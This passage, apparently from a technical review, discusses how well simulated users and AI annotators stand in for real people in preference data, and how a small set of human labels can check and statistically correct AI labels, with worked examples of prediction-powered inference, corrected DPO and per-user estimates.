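GPT-4o also did worse as an assistant when the trained 8B model, UserLM-8b, played the user. It solved 57.4 per cent of mathematics and coding tasks, compared with 74.6 per cent when another copy of GPT-4o played the user. Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as more realistic, but they had no real users attempt these tasks, and UserLM-8b often added demands that weren't in the original task. In the customer-service study, the agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with general models as customers. It did worse with trained simulators than with people, apparently because the simulators struggled to follow the detailed instructions for their role, so a lower success rate doesn't necessarily mean that a simulated user is more realistic.

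Training a model to sound like someone may also not be enough to teach it what they think. *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training an 8B model to respond as a specific person would, using data such as book reviews and Reddit comments. Models trained to reproduce people's exact words did worst. They matched the person's tone but often took the opposite position.

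HumanLM instead learns to infer the likely beliefs, goals, values, emotions, stance or way of communicating behind a user's response. During training, a language model scores each of its descriptions against what the user actually wrote. HumanLM then learns to write a response that fits these descriptions. Across six datasets, its responses matched the main points of the real ones 16 per cent better on average than those of the best alternative. Its score was still very low, at 13.2 out of 100, compared with 9.5 for the untrained model.

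Wu and colleagues also tested HumanLM with 111 people, who each wrote a response to a Reddit post and then compared it with three simulated versions. HumanLM's version was the most similar for 41.4 per cent of them, against 30.6 per cent for the untrained model and 27.9 per cent for a model trained without the descriptions. This is good evidence that the training helped, since the participants judged similarity to their own words. The comparison did not include a much larger model, so it doesn't show whether training can replace capability.

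### Size against training

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared both kinds of simulator. A language model described how the user behaved in each of thousands of real and simulated conversations, for example how they made requests or reacted to mistakes. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 groups and measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across them. A score of 0 means that the two distributions are identical:

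| Simulated user | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users, for comparison | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| HumanLM (8B, trained on Reddit opinions) | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.35 | 0.41 |

Greater capability and training on human behaviour each narrow the gap between simulated and real users, but neither has closed it. GPT-5.4 was closer to real users than its smaller versions, which counts against Naous and colleagues' claim that better assistants make worse simulators. However, only two of the model families improved consistently with size. Training helped small models a great deal. HumanLM equalled the best general models on coding, although its training data came from Reddit discussions. UserLM-8b scored best on writing, but it was trained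 on the same collection of conversations that the test was drawn from, so that score may overstate its ability.

The benefit of training doesn't carry over to every task. In the customer-service study, UserLM-8b scored 62.0 and HumanLM 46.9, well below GPT-4o. Playing a customer with a booking number, a budget and a list of conditions requires accurate role-play, which general models do better. A simulator for personalisation has to follow a detailed profile and still behave like a person.

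Mehri and colleagues got a further small improvement by mixing simulators. Picking Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 at random for each conversation lowered the score on coding to 0.23, apparently because the two models miss somewhat different kinds of user. But matching the population more closely doesn't guarantee a better match to any one person.

None of these studies tested whether a stronger or specially trained simulator ranks personalised models as a particular user would. Kirk and colleagues have released their human conversations and rankings, so other researchers can test this without recruiting anyone. They could have several sizes of one model, a current leading model and a trained simulator rank the same conversations. They could also swap profiles between participants to check whether any improvement came from using information about the individual.

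## How can a small set of human labels check and correct an AI annotator?

A developer who can't afford human labels for every preference pair can usually afford a few hundred, which is enough to compare candidate annotators with the people they are meant to stand in for and to correct some of the chosen annotator's bias. Order-swap filtering needs no human labels, but a label that passes the filter can still fail to match what users want.

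### Choosing an annotator by agreement

Microsoft's search engine Bing is an early example. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) judged language models' labels against feedback from real searchers, who marked results as good, neutral or bad at about the time they searched. This feedback yielded about 2.5 million pairs, each with a better and a worse result. The team then chose the model and prompt whose labels best matched the searchers'.

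On this measure, GPT-4 was 28 per cent more accurate than Bing's typical crowdworkers, at a twentieth of the cost. The best crowdworkers were 19 per cent more accurate than the typical ones, and Microsoft's employees were 24 per cent more accurate. If the team had used crowdworkers' labels as the standard, many of GPT-4's better labels would have counted as errors.

The choice of prompt greatly affected how well GPT-4 agreed with human labels. Thomas and colleagues tested 32 prompts with the same GPT-4 model on 3,000 query-document pairs from a public collection. Agreement with the people who had written the queries ranged from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.64. Having the model rate a page's topic and trustworthiness before its overall relevance raised kappa by 0.21 on average, while having it simulate several raters lowered it by 0.13. Rewording the best prompt in 42 ways produced kappas from 0.50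 to 0.72, with no obvious reason why some versions did better. If a team compares a small and a large annotator using one prompt each, the difference in results may therefore reflect the prompts more than the models.

A newer model isn't always the better choice either. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to predict people's votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. Each evaluator's score is the share of Claude's wins it predicted correctly plus the share of Claude's losses it predicted correctly, so guessing scores 1 and perfect prediction scores 2. GPT-5.2 did better when the rival was Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.46 against 1.31), but GPT-4o-mini did better when it was Gemini 2.5 Flash (1.43 against 1.14). Both scored 1.14 when it was Qwen3-235B. Each figure is based on fewer than 50 human votes, so these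 differences could be due to chance.

### How many labels a comparison needs

If an annotator matches people on a share $a$ of $n$ randomly chosen pairs, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

If an annotator agrees with the human labels on 75 per cent of 400 pairs, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so the true agreement rate probably lies between 71 and 79 per cent. A second annotator that agrees on 78 per cent of another 400 pairs is not clearly better, because the standard error of the difference is about three points.

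Comparing two annotators takes fewer human labels if both annotate the same pairs and people label only those on which the annotators differ. On these pairs, a person's choice matches exactly one annotator, whereas on the rest it matches both or neither and so can't show which is better. If the annotators differ on 20 per cent of pairs and one truly matches people three percentage points more often across all pairs, it will match them on 57.5 per cent of the disputed ones. About 175 human labels, from a pool of 875 pairs, would put that figure two standard errors above 50 per cent. Detecting the difference reliably would take about twice as many labels.

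When a developer tries many annotators and picks the one with the highest score, that score tends to be too high, because the winner was partly lucky. If 20 combinations of model and prompt all had a true agreement of 75 per cent, and their errors were unrelated, the best would score about 79 per cent on 400 pairs. The developer should therefore measure the winner again on fresh labels. Thomas and colleagues checked their choice of prompt by splitting their 3,000 labels in half at random 1,000 times. The prompt that did best on the first half beat the plainest prompt on the second half every time, and the best rewording beat the original wording 989 times.

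Bing also kept checking the labels after the switch. Trained assessors relabelled a sample every week, and a team investigated any change in how often they disagreed with the model. Large changes were rare, and the team sided with the model as often as with the assessors. As the labels improved, Microsoft had to build harder test sets to tell good annotators apart.

### Correcting a win rate

Human labels can also correct the score that an AI evaluator gives a policy. Suppose the evaluator prefers the policy to a baseline on 80 per cent of 10,000 prompts. The standard error is only 0.4 percentage points, but it applies to the evaluator's preferences, not people's. Suppose also that people prefer the policy on 68 per cent of a further 400 prompts chosen at random from the same source.

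*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two sets:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (y_j - f_j)$$

Here $f$ is 1 if the evaluator prefers the policy's response and 0 if not, and $y$ records the person's preference in the same way. The first term is the policy's win rate according to the evaluator on the $N$ prompts without human labels. The second is the average of $y - f$ on the $n$ prompts with both kinds of label.

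If the evaluator also gives the policy 80 per cent on the small set, the difference is $68 - 80 = -12$ points and the corrected win rate is 68 per cent. If it gives the policy 82 per cent there instead, the small set probably suited the policy slightly better than usual. The difference is then −14 points, and the corrected win rate is 66 per cent.

How much the AI labels help depends on how closely they track the human ones. Suppose both sides put the policy's win rate where the first example did, and they disagree on 80 of the 400 prompts. The evaluator alone prefers the policy on 64 of these and people alone prefer it on 16. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points, barely better than the 2.3 points from human labels alone. A tuned version does better by giving the AI labels less influence:

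$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n)$$

where $\bar y$ is the human win rate and $\bar f_N$ and $\bar f_n$ are the evaluator's win rates on the large and small sets. At $\lambda = 0$ this uses only the human labels, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the original formula. The best value here is about 0.58, which reduces the standard error to 2.0 points. The 400 human labels are then worth about 540.

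Chen and colleagues tested the correction on their votes between Claude and its rivals, using human labels for a random tenth of the comparisons and AI labels for the rest. They repeated this 1,000 times, each time calculating a 90 per cent confidence interval, which should contain the true human win rate nine times in ten. Without a correction, the intervals never contained it in three of the six combinations of evaluator and rival, including both with Qwen3-235B as the rival. With the tuned correction, they contained it about as often as they should.

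Those intervals were still 27 to 30 points wide on average. A standard interval from the 41 to 49 human votes alone would be about 24 to 26 points wide. The correction removed the evaluators' bias, but the evaluators' votes seem to have added no precision.

### The limit on what AI labels can save

An uncorrected evaluator is especially unreliable when it judges models better than itself. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that such an evaluator can even reverse the models' ranking. Suppose an evaluator answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and five more, while model B gets the same 80 right and ten more. The evaluator marks only those additional right answers as wrong, so it gives A a score of 95 and B a score of 90.

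Correction can repair the ranking, but it requires human labels, and Dorner and colleagues also prove how few of these the AI labels can save. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the evaluator's verdicts and the human ones. However many AI labels the developer adds, each human label is worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

human labels used alone. If the evaluator agrees with the human verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, then $\rho^2$ is at most one half. The AI labels can then at best halve the number of human labels needed.

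High agreement between an evaluator and people doesn't guarantee that fewer human labels are needed. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the evaluator's verdicts are also right 900 times. In the most favourable case, the evaluator rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. Then $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the evaluator. If the evaluator instead accepts every answer, it still agrees with people 90 per cent of the time but provides no information about which answers are wrong.

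The proof assumes that people label a random sample, that the estimate is unbiased, and that the method uses only the verdicts, without modelling which questions are difficult. It also assumes binary verdicts, though Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for graded scores with prediction-powered inference. Their theorem is meant for tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. When judging is much easier, or the evaluated model is weak, the method can save more human labels. An evaluator that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of human labels needed by up to a factor of four.

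In the experiments with multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the factor stayed below two except when leading models of the time evaluated the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the evaluator's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped a little.

The factor-of-two limit applies less directly to win rates. In an even match the policy's score is 50 per cent, and any useful evaluator agrees with people more often than that, so the theorem's main condition fails. But the formula with $\rho$ still holds. If the evaluator agrees with people on a share $a$ of comparisons and its mistakes favour neither side, then $\rho = 2a - 1$, and the saving exceeds a factor of two only when $a$ is above about 85 per cent.

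Current agreement is often well below that. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched human preferences on 68.3 per cent of comparisons. At that rate, if the two options were evenly matched, 100 human labels would be worth about 115, no matter how many AI labels were added. They would be worth 156 at 80 per cent agreement and 278 at 90 per cent. A more capable evaluator could therefore save many human labels, but most of the benefit comes once agreement is already high.

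A developer also can't stop collecting human labels once the evaluator seems reliable. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if the chance of asking people about a pair of models shrinks to zero, the estimate of that pair's win rate can't keep improving at the usual rate. Human preferences are noisy, so even an accurate evaluator can't entirely replace human labels.

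### Sending some pairs to people

A developer can also divide the labelling of training data between people and a model, as Miranda and colleagues did in 2024. The benefit depends on which pairs people label. Suppose an annotator disagrees with people on 5 per cent of 600 easy pairs and 40 per cent of 400 hard ones, or 190 pairs in all. People would correct about 38 labels if they relabelled 200 pairs chosen at random, and about 80 if all 200 were hard pairs.

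This assumes that the human labels are right. If a second person would agree with the first on only 65 per cent of the hard pairs, having the second person label 200 of them would make just ten more labels match the first person's choices. When people disagree because their tastes differ, the user whose preference the labels represent should label the hard pairs.

People and models can also work on the same pair. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that people guiding a language model produced more accurate labels than people or models alone, particularly on objective tasks where the model could check facts with tools. Retrieving examples suited to each case raised the two reported agreement figures further, from 87 to 93 per cent and from 77 to 84 per cent.

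A developer who sends people only the pairs the annotator is uncertain about can't use those labels to estimate its overall error. The sample contains too many uncertain pairs, and people never see the mistakes the annotator made confidently. One solution is to select pairs randomly, giving every pair some chance of being checked. If people see half of the uncertain pairs and a twentieth of the others, the developer can count each human label on an uncertain pair twice and each of the other labels 20 times when estimating the overall error.

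### Training on many AI labels and a few human ones

Simply mixing a few human labels into a large set of AI labels does little about the bias, because the AI labels still dominate. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the idea behind prediction-powered inference to the DPO loss instead. If $\ell$ is the loss on one pair, $\hat z$ the AI label and $z$ the human one, their method minimises

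$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\big[\ell_j(\hat z_j) - \ell_j(z_j)\big]$$

The first term is ordinary DPO on the AI-labelled pairs. The second uses pairs with both human and AI labels to estimate how much the AI labels distort that loss. The weight $w_j$ gives more influence to pairs that resemble those in the AI-labelled set, which is needed when the human-labelled responses came from a different source.

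When the two labels match, the bracket is zero. Suppose the annotator prefers a long answer, the person prefers a short one, and the policy's implicit score is 1 higher for the long answer. The loss is 0.31 with the AI label and 1.31 with the human label, so the correction adds $w_j$ to the sum, and training can lower the total by favouring the short answer. With 10,000 AI labels, 400 human labels and $w_j = 1$, the correction for this pair counts 25 times as much as an AI-labelled pair. If the annotator generally overrates long answers, the policy should also learn to discount length on pairs that no person has seen.

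The correction for a contradicted pair grows in proportion to the gap between the two scores, so a flexible policy could keep lowering the loss by memorising a few human-labelled pairs. The mathematical guarantee rules this out by assuming that the scores are bounded and the set of possible policies isn't too complex.

One term in that guarantee depends on $\nu/n$, where $\nu$ is the rate at which the annotator and people disagree and $n$ is the number of human labels. Halving $\nu$ reduces this term as much as doubling $n$. If a more capable annotator agrees with people more often, the developer therefore needs fewer human labels to correct it.

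Xia and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, summaries and dialogue, with annotators deliberately biased towards the first response, longer summaries or text typical of the annotator. The annotators agreed with the target labels on 63 to 67 per cent of pairs. Policies corrected using target labels for a fifth of the data came close to policies trained entirely on target labels. The target labels came from models rather than people, with a reward model labelling the film reviews and Claude Haiku 5.5 labelling the rest. The results therefore show that the method can correct one model's preferences towards another's. Human preferences may be less consistent and harder to recover from a small sample.

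*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a similar correction for image-generation models. The correction helped most when the AI labels differed most from people's, and the results were competitive with training on human labels alone.

### Labels from the users themselves

Chat services already collect some first-person labels. ChatGPT, for instance, occasionally shows a user two responses with a prompt to pick the better one. The user knows what they wanted, but may click on either just to continue. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a way to estimate how carefully each user chooses.

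Their method takes the two responses from different models, one of which is generally better. Let $\mu$ be the share of comparisons in which careful users prefer the better model, and $\eta$ a user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. The user then picks the better model's response with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac12\right)$$

If $\mu$ is 0.7 and a user picks the better model 60 times out of 100, their estimated attentiveness is 0.5. An algorithm called *expectation–maximisation* improves on such separate estimates. It estimates each user's attentiveness from their choices and from how attentiveness varies across users, uses the results to update its estimate of that variation, and repeats. The developer then keeps only the labels from users whose estimated attentiveness is above a chosen level. Cai and Li report that this filtering improved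 training.

The method needs an outside estimate of $\mu$, because clicks alone can't separate $\mu$ from a user's attentiveness. A fully attentive user with a $\mu$ of 0.6 picks the better model as often as a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 and a $\mu$ of 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating $\mu$ by having engineers or language experts label a few tens of comparisons. Their main analysis assumes that $\mu$ is the same for everyone.

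One user's record is also weak evidence. After 100 choices, the standard error of the share is about five percentage points. Dividing by $\mu - \tfrac12$, which is only 0.2, gives a standard error of about 0.25 for the attentiveness estimate, or half the estimate's value in the example.

The assumption of a shared $\mu$ is a more serious problem for personalisation, because attentiveness here means agreement with what most people prefer. Suppose the better model writes thorough answers and the weaker one writes short ones. A user who carefully picks the short answer half the time would get an attentiveness of 0, and the filter would remove the labels that reveal an unusual taste. A fairer test would be whether the user's earlier choices predict their later ones, which they would if the user consistently preferred short answers but not if they clicked at random.

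### When the target is one user

A corrected win rate can be accurate for the population as a whole but wrong for most of the people in it. In the earlier example, correction lowered the evaluator's win rate from 80 per cent to 68 per cent. Suppose four-fifths of users prefer the policy 77.5 per cent of the time and the rest prefer it only 30 per cent of the time. The average is 68 per cent, which is almost ten points too low for the first group and 38 points too high for the second. More human labels from the same population would make the estimate of the average more precise, but it would still be wrong for both groups.

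Shen, Yao and colleagues prove in *MiCRo* that more data can't remove the error from pooled training when groups of people have different preferences. For example, correcting an annotator's bias towards length could leave it with the average user's taste, which would still produce wrong labels for somebody who likes short answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that reward models trained on pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant patterns, such as text format, which is another reason not to mix such users.

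Some labels therefore have to come from the user, but the developer doesn't have to start from nothing. A standard statistical approach is to begin with the population's correction and move towards the user's own as evidence accumulates. If $\bar d$ is the average human-minus-AI difference in the population and $d_u$ the difference on $m$ comparisons by this user, the estimate is

$$\bar d + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2/m}\,(d_u - \bar d)$$

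where $\tau$ measures how much the true difference varies between users and $s$ how much a single comparison varies. Suppose $\bar d$ is −12 points, $\tau$ is 15 and $s$ is 43. For a user whose own difference is −40 points, five comparisons would move the correction to about −23 and twenty to about −32. The corrected win rate for this user would fall from 68 per cent to 57 and then 48 per cent.

This formula adjusts the policy's average score for the user, but not the individual labels. To correct the labels, the annotator has to learn which responses this person likes, for example from earlier choices in its prompt. The developer should keep some randomly chosen comparisons out of that prompt to test whether the annotator predicts the user's choices. Most people won't label hundreds of pairs, so this test has to be small. With 20 comparisons, an agreement of 75 per cent has a standard error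 of almost ten points, so the developer can identify an annotator that badly misjudges a user but can't choose between two good ones. To compare annotators, the developer has to pool these tests over many users, checking the labels for each user against that user's own choices.
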